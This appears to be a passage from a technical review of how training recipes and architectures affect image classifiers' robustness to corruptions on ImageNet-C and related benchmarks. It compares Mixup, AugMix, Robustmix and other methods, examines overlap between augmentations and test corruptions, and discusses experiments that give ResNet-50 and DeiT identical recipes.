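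Erichson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *NoisyMix*, combined AugMix images and a consistency loss with two further ingredients. They blended pairs of examples, either as images or as features inside the network, and they added random noise at the same points. They report average accuracy on ImageNet-C instead of mCE:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | All 15 corruptions | Without the three noise types |
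|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Stylized images | 74.9% | 45.2% | 46.6% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 46.2% | 48.4% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| NoisyMix | 77.6% | 52.3% | 52.4% |

NoisyMix led AugMix by four points overall but by only two without the noise corruptions. Erichson and colleagues published the second set of figures because training with noise gives NoisyMix an obvious advantage on noisy test images. They trained NoisyMix themselves but took the other networks from public sources, so smaller differences in the table may reflect other parts of the recipes.

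ResNet-50's error fell by 7 points with Mixup, 9 with AugMix and 13 with NoisyMix. Changing only the training recipe can therefore reduce a ResNet-50's error by at least ten points, the gap between it and DeiT-S in the opening comparison, which probably used the same kind of measure. These results don't show that the DeiT recipe would have the same effect, because it includes neither AugMix nor added noise, and it combines Mixup with CutMix.

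Combining two ingredients can produce a gain close to the sum of their separate gains, or a larger one. In Atienza's experiments, Mixup lowered mCE by 4.9 points, AutoAugment (a set of operations chosen by an automated search) lowered it by 2.2, and the two together lowered it by 7.2, almost exactly the sum. On CIFAR-100-C, Erichson and colleagues gained 2.1 points of accuracy from noise, 5.8 from blending features and 11.3 from both, which is more than the sum.

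But combined methods can also cancel each other's benefits. Huang and colleagues' Wide ResNet had an error of 50.0% on CIFAR-100-C after plain training, 33.3% with AugMix, and 50.1% with Mixup, CutMix and AugMix together. They suspected that the combination distorted images too heavily and made some look like a class missing from their labels. Hendrycks and colleagues found a smaller increase on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, where adding Mixup to AugMix raised the corruption error from 11.2% to 13.3%. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of a whole modern recipe by testing its ingredients one at a time.

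### Why a survey found little benefit on CIFAR-100-C

In *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021) concluded that neither Mixup nor CutMix is much better than plain training when images are corrupted. They collected CIFAR-100-C results from three earlier papers, including the AugMix paper, and did not train networks themselves. The table compares the AugMix paper's results with those of three other groups.

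| Experiment | Plain error | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, mean of four networks | 55.6% | 52.6% | 55.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, mean of four networks | 50.0% | 45.9% | 50.5% |
| Erichson and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 51.6% | 45.8% | 52.1% |
| Erichson and colleagues, Wide ResNet | 52.6% | 46.1% | 51.5% |
| Chun and colleagues, PyramidNet | 45.1% | 42.8% | 49.8% |

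There is little disagreement about CutMix, which made almost no difference in four of the five rows and clearly did harm in the fifth. Mixup reduced the error in every row, by between 2.3 and 6.5 points. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a substantial improvement. In the AugMix paper, Mixup's three-point gain looks minor next to AugMix's 17-point gain.

Training settings may explain why Mixup's gain was smaller in one experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues than in most of the others. They used a weight decay of 0.0001 with Mixup and 0.0005 with every other method, so their comparison changed two ingredients. They also trained two of the four networks for 100 epochs, whereas Erichson and colleagues trained for 200. The dataset matters too. On CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues found that Mixup lowered the average error from 29.0% to 23.5%, a reduction of almost a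 fifth.

Large gains and losses can also average out to a result close to the baseline. On CIFAR-100-C, CutMix raised the accuracy of Erichson and colleagues' ResNet-18 from 54.8% to 59.8% on snow but lowered it from 22.1% to 13.1% on Gaussian noise. They trained each network with five seeds, and the average results for Mixup and CutMix did not overlap across seeds.

### Training for longer

Modern recipes also train for more epochs than the classic one. In *Robustmix*, Ngnawé, Abemgnigni and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-50 for two lengths of time, both with and without Mixup.

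| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 200 epochs | 76.3% | 76.9 |
| Plain, 600 epochs | 76.3% | 78.1 |
| Mixup, 200 epochs | 77.5% | 68.1 |
| Mixup, 600 epochs | 78.2% | 67.5 |

Tripling the training length did not improve the plain network's clean accuracy and made its mCE slightly worse. With Mixup, both measures improved slightly. The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of length, because Ngnawé and colleagues used a cosine schedule for the 600-epoch runs and an older standard setup for the shorter ones. The changes of 1.2 and 0.6 points are also small enough that repeated runs might give different results. Still, these results give no evidence that more epochs alone make a ResNet-50 more robust.

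Longer training seems to help mainly because strong augmentation needs time to work. In Atienza's ResNet-50 experiments, combining CutMix with AutoAugment lowered clean accuracy from 76.4% to 75.5% in 90-epoch runs but raised it from 76.8% to 78.5% in 270-epoch runs. Atienza tested corruption robustness only after the longer runs, so this comparison covers only clean accuracy. Ngnawé and colleagues also found that their augmentation method worked much better with 600 epochs than with 200.

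### Early layers during training

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* that the first layers of a network become less robust as training continues, even while the whole network gets better at classifying clean images. If so, training a network for longer might not make it more robust.

Researchers began by measuring robustness layer by layer in ResNet-50 with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on one layer's output to test how well that output predicts an image's class. AugMix, Mixup and a modern recipe from the TorchVision library all narrowed the gap between clean and corrupted images at layers 40 and 49. At layers 1 and 10, the gap stayed almost the same as in the plain network. These recipes therefore seem to improve robustness mostly in the later layers.

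Yang and colleagues then followed a ResNet-18 through training with two measurements:

- Centered kernel alignment gives a score for the similarity between two sets of features, in this case from clean and corrupted versions of the same images. In the early layers, similarity fell steadily during training, and it fell further at higher severities. In deeper layers it fluctuated without a clear decline.
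- Mutual information estimates how much the features of a clean image reveal about those of its corrupted version. This also declined in the early layers but stayed level in the last stage of the network.

One experiment tested whether the early layers affect the rest of the network by taking those layers' weights from different points in training, freezing them and retraining everything else. Disturbing the input images raised the loss more steeply when the frozen weights came from later epochs than when they came from an early one.

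This observation led to two training methods. The first freezes the early layers after a few epochs and continues training the later layers. The second, rewinding, saves the early layers' weights, restores them later in training and then updates them at a much lower learning rate. A plain ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs had an average accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet-C. Freezing raised it to 42.5% and rewinding to 43.1%.

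These interventions support the claim that ordinary training of the early layers reduces robustness. But another experiment by Yang and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that those layers first have to learn something robust. They froze the early layers of ResNet-18 at different points between epoch 0 and epoch 40, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and robustness drifted slightly downwards as they froze the layers later. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting values, so they cannot have learned robust features. A simpler explanation is that limiting how closely the early layers fit clean images is enough to help.

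On a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, freezing lowered mCE from 76.9 to 73.4 but also reduced clean accuracy from 76.9% to 74.3%. With AugMix, it left clean accuracy unchanged but lowered mCE by only 0.9 points.

Ngnawé and colleagues' plain network got slightly worse between 200 and 600 epochs, which would fit with early layers fading. But the two experiments cover different ranges of epochs, and Yang and colleagues' base recipe stopped at 90.

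### Label smoothing and other regularization

Chun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with six sets of training ingredients, each with and without label smoothing. One of the ingredients, ShakeDrop, randomly disturbs the signal inside the network during training.

| Other ingredients | mCE without label smoothing | mCE with label smoothing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.55 | 74.44 | −3.11 |
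| Mixup | 71.88 | 69.14 | −2.74 |
| ShakeDrop | 74.87 | 73.10 | −1.77 |
| CutMix | 78.29 | 76.55 | −1.74 |
| Cutout | 78.01 | 76.54 | −1.47 |
| CutMix and ShakeDrop | 74.69 | 76.14 | +1.45 |

Label smoothing helped most when it was the only addition, and it made results worse when the network already had both CutMix and ShakeDrop. One reason may be that Mixup and CutMix already replace a single correct label with a mixture. Chun and colleagues found that smoothing these mixtures further can leave predictions with too little confidence. Even alone, label smoothing does not always help. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised their PyramidNet's error from 45.1% to 46.5%.

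In Yang and colleagues' comparison, sharpness-aware training (SAM) raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C by only 0.6 points. DAMP, which multiplies the weights by random factors during training, raised it by 2.2 points. Both methods aim to make a network less sensitive to changes in its weights, but that stability need not carry over fully to changes in the input, such as image corruption.

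Atienza tried to stabilize predictions more directly with AgMax, which gives the network two altered versions of each image and rewards it when its predictions for them share information. AgMax raised clean accuracy in all eight 270-epoch ResNet-50 comparisons, but its effect on mCE ranged from 0.5 points better to 1.1 points worse. AugMix's consistency loss did help on CIFAR, so the benefit of rewarding agreement probably depends on how the images are altered.

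### Frequency, smoothness and shape

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why some recipes work, including one based on spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of coarse patterns, such as large areas of light and shade, and fine ones, such as fur or grain. Fine patterns, which have high spatial frequency, can help a network classify clean images, but noise easily obscures them.

Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns of a single frequency to CIFAR-10 images. High-frequency waves raised a plain Wide ResNet's error above 80%, while low-frequency waves raised it only slightly. Training with AugMix made the network far more resistant to medium and high frequencies, but training with Cutout did not.

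Ngnawé and colleagues designed Robustmix to change a network's reliance on frequency deliberately. The method splits two images into low-frequency and high-frequency bands at a random cutoff $c$, and blends each band in its own proportion:

$$\tilde{x} = \text{Low}(\lambda_L x_1 + (1-\lambda_L)x_2,\, c) + \text{High}(\lambda_H x_1 + (1-\lambda_H)x_2,\, c)$$

The label gives each band a weight:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda_c\left[\lambda_L y_1 + (1-\lambda_L)y_2\right] + (1-\lambda_c)\left[\lambda_H y_1 + (1-\lambda_H)y_2\right]$$

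Here $\lambda_c$ is the share of the images' energy (the sum of squared pixel values) that lies in the low band. Most of the energy in photographs is at low frequencies, so this share is usually large. Suppose it is 0.95, and an image of a boathouse supplies 80% of the low band and 10% of the high band, with an image of a dog supplying the rest. The boathouse gets $0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.765$ of the label even though most of the fine detail comes from the dog, so the network learns to rely mainly on the coarse pattern.

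Robustmix gave ResNet-50 an mCE of 61.2 after 600 epochs, compared with 67.5 for Mixup and 78.1 for plain training. When Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the energy share in the label with the cutoff, mCE rose to 67.7, about the same as Mixup. The method's advantage over Mixup therefore depends on how much weight the label gives to low frequencies, which is good evidence for the frequency explanation. The Robustmix network also kept more of its accuracy when the researchers filtered out fine detail.

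But resistance to high-frequency disturbance is not enough to make a network robust to image corruption. Adversarial training exposes a network to small, deliberately harmful changes, and Erichson and colleagues note that it protects mainly against high-frequency ones. Their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 32.1% on ImageNet-C, seven points below the plain network. In fog, which mostly alters coarse patterns, its accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 45.8% for the plain network. Its lower clean accuracy of 63.9% explains some of the overall loss, but the drop in fog is far too large to be explained that way.

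Mixing may also improve robustness by making predictions smoother. Mixup trains a network to change its answer gradually as one image turns into another, so a small corruption should be less likely to push an image across a boundary between classes. Erichson and colleagues support this argument mathematically for NoisyMix by showing that its loss is approximately an upper limit on a sum that includes the loss under the worst small change to each image. Reducing the NoisyMix loss therefore helps keep that worst-case loss low. Their proof covers two classes, small amounts of mixing and noise, and a network that behaves linearly around each training image, so it does not directly describe a full ImageNet classifier.

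CutMix is a problem for the smoothness explanation. The fast gradient sign method is an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. Under this attack, Chun and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an error of 91.9% after plain training, 75.6% with Mixup and 69.0% with CutMix. CutMix gave the best protection against the attack, yet it had the worst mCE of the three. Atienza found the same order of errors under the weakest attack tested. Smoothness in the directions an attacker would choose is evidently a poor predictor of performance in snow or noise.

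The best-known explanation is shape bias. Researchers measure it with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture. Corruptions often destroy texture but leave outlines visible, so a network that relies on shape should classify corrupted images more accurately.

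| Network and training | Shape bias | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain | 19.3% | 76.9 to 78.1 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 22.7% | 67.5 to 68.1 |
| ResNet-50, Robustmix | 37.0% | 61.2 |
| EfficientNet-B5, plain | 44.4% | 65.6 |
| EfficientNet-B5, Mixup | 48.3% | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B5, Robustmix | 66.1% | 51.7 |

The figures come from Ngnawé and colleagues, and the ranges cover networks they trained for two different lengths of time. Within each architecture, mCE falls as shape bias rises, but not in proportion. On ResNet-50, Mixup lowered mCE by about nine or ten points while raising shape bias by only 3.4 points. Switching from Mixup to Robustmix raised shape bias by another 14.3 points but lowered mCE by only six or seven. The plain EfficientNet-B5 also has a higher shape bias than the ResNet-50 trained with Robustmix, yet its mCE is higher.

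Studies designed to test the link between shape bias and corruption robustness reached similar conclusions. Mummadi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, trained networks on different combinations of natural images, edge maps and stylized images. They found no clear correlation between the two, and concluded that stylized training helps because of the variety of styles, with shape bias as a by-product. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 models from different training methods and found that neither shape bias nor frequency preferences were enough to predict how well the models generalized overall. Experiments still support frequency better than shape bias as an explanation for Robustmix, but no single property explains all the recipes that work.

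### Effect sizes on ResNet-50

The table lists changes in mCE relative to each paper's own comparison network, and negative numbers are improvements. Figures marked "about" are estimated from average accuracy, using AlexNet's average error of about 79%. Few of these experiments report repeated runs on ImageNet-C, so differences of a point or less may be noise.

| Change to the recipe | Source | mCE before | mCE after | Change |
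|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Chun and colleagues | 77.6 | 71.9 | −5.7 |
| Mixup | Atienza | 74.8 | 69.9 | −4.9 |
| Mixup | Huang and colleagues | 78.6 | 76.5 | −2.1 |
| Mixup, 200 epochs | Ngnawé and colleagues | 76.9 | 68.1 | −8.8 |
| Mixup, 600 epochs | Ngnawé and colleagues | 78.1 | 67.5 | −10.6 |
| CutMix | Chun and colleagues | 77.6 | 78.3 | +0.7 |
| CutMix | Atienza | 74.8 | 75.0 | +0.2 |
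| CutMix | Huang and colleagues | 78.6 | 77.2 | −1.4 |
| Mixup and AutoAugment | Atienza | 74.8 | 67.6 | −7.2 |
| AugMix, probably with longer training | Hendrycks and colleagues | 80.6 | 68.4 | −12.2 |
| AugMix | Huang and colleagues | 78.6 | 68.5 | −10.1 |
| Robustmix, 600 epochs | Ngnawé and colleagues | 78.1 | 61.2 | −16.9 |
| NoisyMix | Erichson and colleagues | about 77 | about 60 | about −17 |
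| 600 epochs instead of 200, plain | Ngnawé and colleagues | 76.9 | 78.1 | +1.2 |
| 600 epochs instead of 200, with Mixup | Ngnawé and colleagues | 68.1 | 67.5 | −0.6 |
| Label smoothing | Chun and colleagues | 77.55 | 74.44 | −3.1 |
| ShakeDrop | Chun and colleagues | 77.6 | 74.9 | −2.7 |
| Sharpness-aware training | Yang and colleagues | about 77 | about 76 | about −1 |
| Random weight perturbation | Yang and colleagues | about 77 | about 74 | about −3 |
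| Freezing early layers | Yang and colleagues | about 77 | about 73 | about −4 |
| Rewinding early layers | Yang and colleagues | about 77 | about 72 | about −5 |

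## Overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions

Augmentation overlap is the resemblance between the transformations applied to training images and the corruptions in the test. A network trained on randomly darkened and brightened photographs will probably make fewer mistakes on ImageNet-C's brightness corruption. It may still do no better on distortions that were absent from its training, which is what ImageNet-C should measure. Overlap matters when comparing architectures because newer models are often trained with RandAugment, while the classic ResNet recipe uses only crops and flips.

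### Operations that resemble ImageNet-C corruptions

RandAugment's original list has 14 operations. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) compares them with the 15 corruptions and describes the overlap as small, mainly contrast, brightness and sharpness. AutoAugment selects from almost the same operations, plus Cutout and sample pairing, which combines two images.

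| Training operation | Similar corruption | In AugMix? |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Brightness | No |
| Contrast | Contrast | No |
| Sharpness | Blur, at settings that soften the image | No |
| Color | Saturation, one of the four extra types | No |
| Cutout | No close match | No |
| Autocontrast, equalize | Contrast, more loosely | Yes |
| Solarize | Impulse noise | Yes |
| Translation | Motion blur, if shifted copies overlap | Yes |

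Hendrycks and colleagues left the first five operations out of AugMix and added no noise or blur. They also removed those five from AutoAugment before comparing the two methods. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (2024) keeps the overlapping operations in its version of AutoAugment, so results reported for AutoAugment can involve different amounts of overlap.

Removing training operations that share a name with a test corruption may not remove the overlap. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with a single basic operation. They overlaid randomly altered copies of each training image, much as AugMix does, and then tested the networks on motion blur. No network had trained on blur, but those trained with translation, shear or rotation clearly beat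 the baseline network. Operations that change only color gave no gain. Overlaid copies of a shifted image look like motion blur, which probably explains the difference.

### Minimal sample distance

Mintun and colleagues then developed a way to measure such similarities:

1. Train a classifier with only default augmentation, and use its last hidden layer to turn each image $x$ into a list of features, $\hat{f}(x)$.
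2. Apply a transformation $t$ to a fixed sample of images, $D_S$, and average the change in their features:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_S}\left[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\right]$$

3. Draw a large set $A$ of transformations from the augmentation scheme $p_a$, and find the one closest to the average effect of the corruption $p_c$:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A} \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_c}[f(c)] \right\|$$

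The minimal sample distance (MSD) is the distance between a corruption and the closest transformation sampled from an augmentation scheme. If one of 100,000 sampled transformations closely resembles fog, the scheme has a small MSD to fog even if the other 99,999 do not resemble it.

Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum distance because networks can learn from rare examples. In one experiment, they trained a network on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and gradually reduced the share of impulse noise. The distance between the average augmentation and impulse noise grew steadily, but the network's error on impulse noise stayed low until that share was almost zero.

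To test minimal sample distance (MSD), Mintun and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic augmentation operations. For each corruption, they calculated the rank correlation between MSD and error, where 1 means that both rank the augmentation schemes in the same order. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions and reached 0.90 for impulse noise. It was only 0.27 for brightness, so the measure works poorly for one of the most obvious cases of overlap. They suggest that brightness varies too much between images for averaged features to capture it.

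Published methods mostly followed the same pattern. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to random squares of an image, was close to the noise corruptions and to glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels. AutoAugment was close to contrast and defocus blur, but its distance to fog did not predict its error on foggy images.

Training on images that match one statistic of a test corruption does not necessarily improve accuracy on that corruption. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a network on noise with the same average mix of frequencies as fog. Its accuracy in the most severe fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for ordinary training.

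### A test with dissimilar corruptions

If an augmentation helps partly because it resembles the test corruptions, it should help less on corruptions it doesn't resemble. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and noise patterns. They assembled many candidate sets of ten from these and kept only the sets on which a network trained with default augmentation had about the same average error as on ImageNet-C. They then selected the ten corruption types that added most to the distance from ImageNet-C in feature space.

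The final set consists of five kinds of noise (blue, brown, plasma, Perlin and single-frequency), checkerboards, concentric sine waves, sparkles, inverse sparkles and caustic refraction, a distortion like light passing through water. Mintun and colleagues decided how to select the corruptions before they looked at results for any augmentation, so they did not choose corruptions to make particular methods fail.

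The table shows average errors for ResNet-50, without AlexNet normalization, and each method's gain over plain training. ANT adds noise that a second network learns to make harmful. DeepAugment alters images by disturbing an internal representation of them.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
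| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost some of its gain. Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth, while AugMix kept three-fifths. AugMix's loss shows that excluding the operations that obviously overlap with the test corruptions did not eliminate the overlap, but its remaining gain of 5.3 points is good evidence of some general robustness.

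AutoAugment kept the largest share, but its gain came almost entirely from blue noise and checkerboards. Without those two types, its error was 57.3%, compared with 57.4% for plain training. Mintun and colleagues think AutoAugment's geometric operations helped with checkerboards because they leave empty areas in the image, similar to the covered squares. The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar can therefore still resemble a training augmentation, even though they are unlike those in ImageNet-C.

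### ConvNeXt and other architecture claims

When a newer architecture is trained with augmentations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions and an older one is not, part of the gap between their scores may come from the newer model's familiarity with the test. The leaderboard site OpenCodePapers lists ConvNeXt-XL, the largest ConvNeXt, with an mCE of 38.8 and the note "augmentation overlap with ImageNet-C".

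In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) used RandAugment at strength 9 both to pretrain the model on the larger ImageNet-22K and to fine-tune it on ordinary ImageNet. They do not list its operations, but the standard set includes brightness, contrast and sharpness. They also used random erasing in both stages, and Mixup and CutMix in pretraining. In their robustness appendix, they write that they used no specialized modules or additional fine-tuning, but they don't discuss overlap between the training augmentations and the test corruptions.

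ConvNeXt is the only entry on the leaderboard with this note, but the lack of a note is not evidence that a model trained without overlapping operations. Liu and colleagues describe ConvNeXt's recipe as close to those of DeiT and Swin, and the DeiT recipe uses RandAugment at the same strength.

Training directly on brightness and contrast changes can't explain most of the smaller ConvNeXt-T's lead over ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues report an mCE of 53.2 for ConvNeXt-T and 76.7 for ResNet-50, a gap of 23.5 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured ResNet-50's corruption errors as 57 for brightness and 71 for contrast. If it made no mistakes on those two types, its mCE would fall by only (57 + 71) / 15 = 8.5 points.

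Looser similarities between augmentations and corruptions could explain more of the gain, but the ImageNet-C-bar results show little sign of this. ConvNeXt-T misclassified 40.0% of those images, compared with 57.7% for ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C, their mCEs correspond to average errors of about 42% and 61%. ConvNeXt-T made about 31% fewer errors than ResNet-50 on both sets. However, random erasing might have helped it with checkerboards, and the two models differ in the rest of their recipes. Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with nearly the same recipe as ConvNeXt, but they report robustness results only for the ResNet-50 trained with the older recipe.

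Mintun and colleagues' tests of released models support the same conclusion for a small vision transformer. Its error was 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar, and its lead over the plain ResNet-50 grew from 13.6 points on the first to 16.6 on the second. They cite the DeiT paper for this model, so it was probably trained with RandAugment. By contrast, a small EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student led the ordinary version of the same network by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Overlap can therefore account for much of Noisy Student's advantage on ImageNet-C but little of the vision transformer's.

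### Reading results by corruption type

Breaking results down by corruption type can help identify overlap. If a model leads mainly because it was trained on altered contrast, its advantage should be large on contrast and small on unrelated corruptions. The ImageNet-C documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, recommends checking all 15 results because some methods help with certain corruptions and hurt with others. Yin and colleagues report that training with Gaussian noise helps with noise and many kinds of blur but hurts with fog and low contrast. An architecture trained with added noise might show the same pattern.

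In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, AugMix lowered ResNet-50's corruption error by 12 points on average, with the largest gains on contrast (21 points) and motion blur (18 points). Both corruptions loosely match some of AugMix's operations, but a check for identical names would have missed the overlap.

However, a large gain on one corruption type does not prove overlap. In the same experiments, a network with MaxBlur pooling, an architectural change that smooths the pooled output, had a corruption error 11 points lower than the standard network on contrast and 12 points lower on fog. The researchers used already trained MaxBlur networks, so differences in training may also have contributed. A breakdown by corruption type is best used to find suspicious results, which researchers can then test by retraining without the suspected augmentation.

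### Deployment and attribution

Developers have good reason to train on altered brightness and contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that brightness varies with daylight and contrast with lighting conditions, so a classifier used outdoors needs to handle both. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* notes that some earlier models already used such changes in training.

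Although these reasons justify the training, they don't show that the architecture caused the gains, because an older network might gain just as much from the same operations. The Noisy Student paper partly avoids this problem by comparing its largest model with a version also trained with RandAugment.

Deployed models must also be robust to conditions their developers did not anticipate. Mintun and colleagues therefore suggest treating augmentations as training data and corruptions as test data, with a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. A developer who relied on ImageNet-C alone would greatly overestimate the general benefit of Patch Gaussian.

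The gains can disappear on test images that are less like the training augmentations. *ImageNet-D* (2024) uses synthetic images from a diffusion model. Stylized training, AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment all lower mCE on ImageNet-C, but on ImageNet-D they did no better than the baseline or did worse. More training data did help, since ConvNeXt did better when it was first trained on the larger ImageNet-22K.

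### Newer tests across architectures

Recent studies often add ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC to the original benchmark. According to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions that use a scene's three-dimensional structure to imitate real distortions. Yang and colleagues used all three sets to test five architectures on 100 ImageNet classes. The last three columns show mCE.

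| Network | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | C-bar | 3DCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6% | 95.8 | 94.4 | 88.8 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4% | 88.8 | 92.5 | 84.8 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 85.6% | 88.3 | 88.4 | 83.3 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6% | 73.7 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
| MambaOut-femto | 94.1% | 60.0 | 54.7 | 57.7 |

The ranking is the same on all three sets, so it does not depend on the particular corruptions in ImageNet-C. But it is also the same as the ranking by clean accuracy, so it is unclear how much the architectures themselves contribute.

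The ranking of training methods is less stable. In Yang and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-50 on all 1,000 classes, AutoAugment had a lower mCE than CutMix on ImageNet-C (73.2 versus 76.9) but a slightly higher one on ImageNet-C-bar (76.9 versus 76.4).

*Later Is Better* (2026) reports accuracy on individual ImageNet-C-bar corruptions for DeiT-S and ViT-S, which have essentially the same architecture but different training. Both models used a method that reduces the number of image patches to save computation. At the highest severity, DeiT-S was 6.8 points more accurate than ViT-S on sine waves and 6.0 points more accurate on brown noise, but 2.7 points less accurate on blue noise. Differences in training can therefore favor either model, even on corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C.

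## Experiments that give different architectures the same recipe

If two architectures share a training recipe and still differ in robustness, the difference must come from the architecture, at least under that recipe. Bai and colleagues applied this test to ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, which started with a ten-point gap between them. They trained more ResNet-50s, each with some or all of DeiT-S's recipe.

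### ResNet-50 with the transformer's recipe

Bai and colleagues first replaced ResNet-50's step schedule with a cosine schedule, then tried AdamW in place of SGD, and then added combinations of RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. They also trained a ResNet-50 with the same optimizer, schedule and augmentations as DeiT-S. Every run lasted 100 epochs.

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Reported mCE | Gap to DeiT-S |
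|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: SGD, step schedule (default) | 76.9% | 57.9 | 9.9 |
| ResNet-50: SGD, cosine schedule | 77.4% | 56.9 | 8.9 |
| ResNet-50: AdamW, cosine schedule | 76.4% | 59.3 | 11.3 |
| ResNet-50: SGD, cosine, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 56.3 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50: SGD, cosine, Mixup and CutMix | 77.1% | 55.1 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50: SGD, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4% | 54.0 | 6.0 |
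| ResNet-50: SGD, cosine, RandAugment and Mixup (best) | 75.7% | 52.3 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50: AdamW, cosine, all three (fully aligned) | 76.3% | 55.6 | 7.6 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8% | 48.0 | – |

These mCEs are most likely plain average error rates, so one point is about one image in a hundred.

Full alignment helped ResNet-50 less than some partial changes did. With SGD and a cosine schedule, the three augmentations lowered its error by 2.9 points, but also switching to AdamW raised it again by 1.6 points. Dropping CutMix and keeping SGD produced the best result. That fits the recipe-only experiments, in which CutMix improved corruption robustness little or not at all.

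Full alignment closes 2.3 points (23%) of the original 9.9-point gap, leaving 7.6. The best recipe closes 5.6 points (57%), leaving 4.3. Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe is not the key to the gap, and that changing the training has only subtle effects on this kind of robustness. The fully aligned run supports that conclusion, since about three-quarters of the gap remained, but the best recipe doesn't, because it removed more than half of the gap without changing the architecture. A safer conclusion is that architecture and recipe both matter, and that none of the recipes they tried brought ResNet-50 level with DeiT-S.

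They picked the best recipe by its scores on the robustness tests themselves rather than on separate tuning images. This inflates ResNet-50's scores a little, so the true remaining gap may be slightly larger than 4.3 points. In later repeats of similar experiments, scores on corrupted images had a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.6 points, so luck probably accounts for little of the improvement.

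A more important limitation is that the search covered only three augmentations. It left out AugMix, which lowered ResNet-50's error by about nine points in Erichson and colleagues' comparison. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix might match this DeiT-S, although DeiT-S might improve with AugMix too. Bai and colleagues did not search for a better DeiT-S recipe or report corruption results for a DeiT-S trained with the ResNet recipe.

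### Longer training and larger networks

Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe for both architectures.

| Model, 300 epochs | Clean accuracy | Reported mCE |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 50.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 80.2% | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | 79.9% | 42.8 |
| ResNet-200 | 82.1% | 40.8 |
| DeiT-B | 81.8% | 38.0 |

Longer training with more regularization improved ResNet-50 by 5.3 points and DeiT-S by 5.2 over the fully aligned 100-epoch runs. The gap between them barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.5 points.

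These runs also show how much comparing released models could mislead. The default ResNet-50 (57.9) and the 300-epoch DeiT-S (42.8) differ by 15.1 points, but retraining ResNet-50 with the DeiT recipe removes 7.6 points of that gap, or about half.

Bai and colleagues called this comparison unfair because DeiT-S was also 1.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images. They preferred to compare DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which has about twice as many parameters and similar clean accuracy. DeiT-S led that comparison by 3.0 points on corrupted images. DeiT-B led ResNet-200, also similar in clean accuracy, by 2.8 points. The transformers were still more robust in these pairs, but by much less than in the comparison with ResNet-50.

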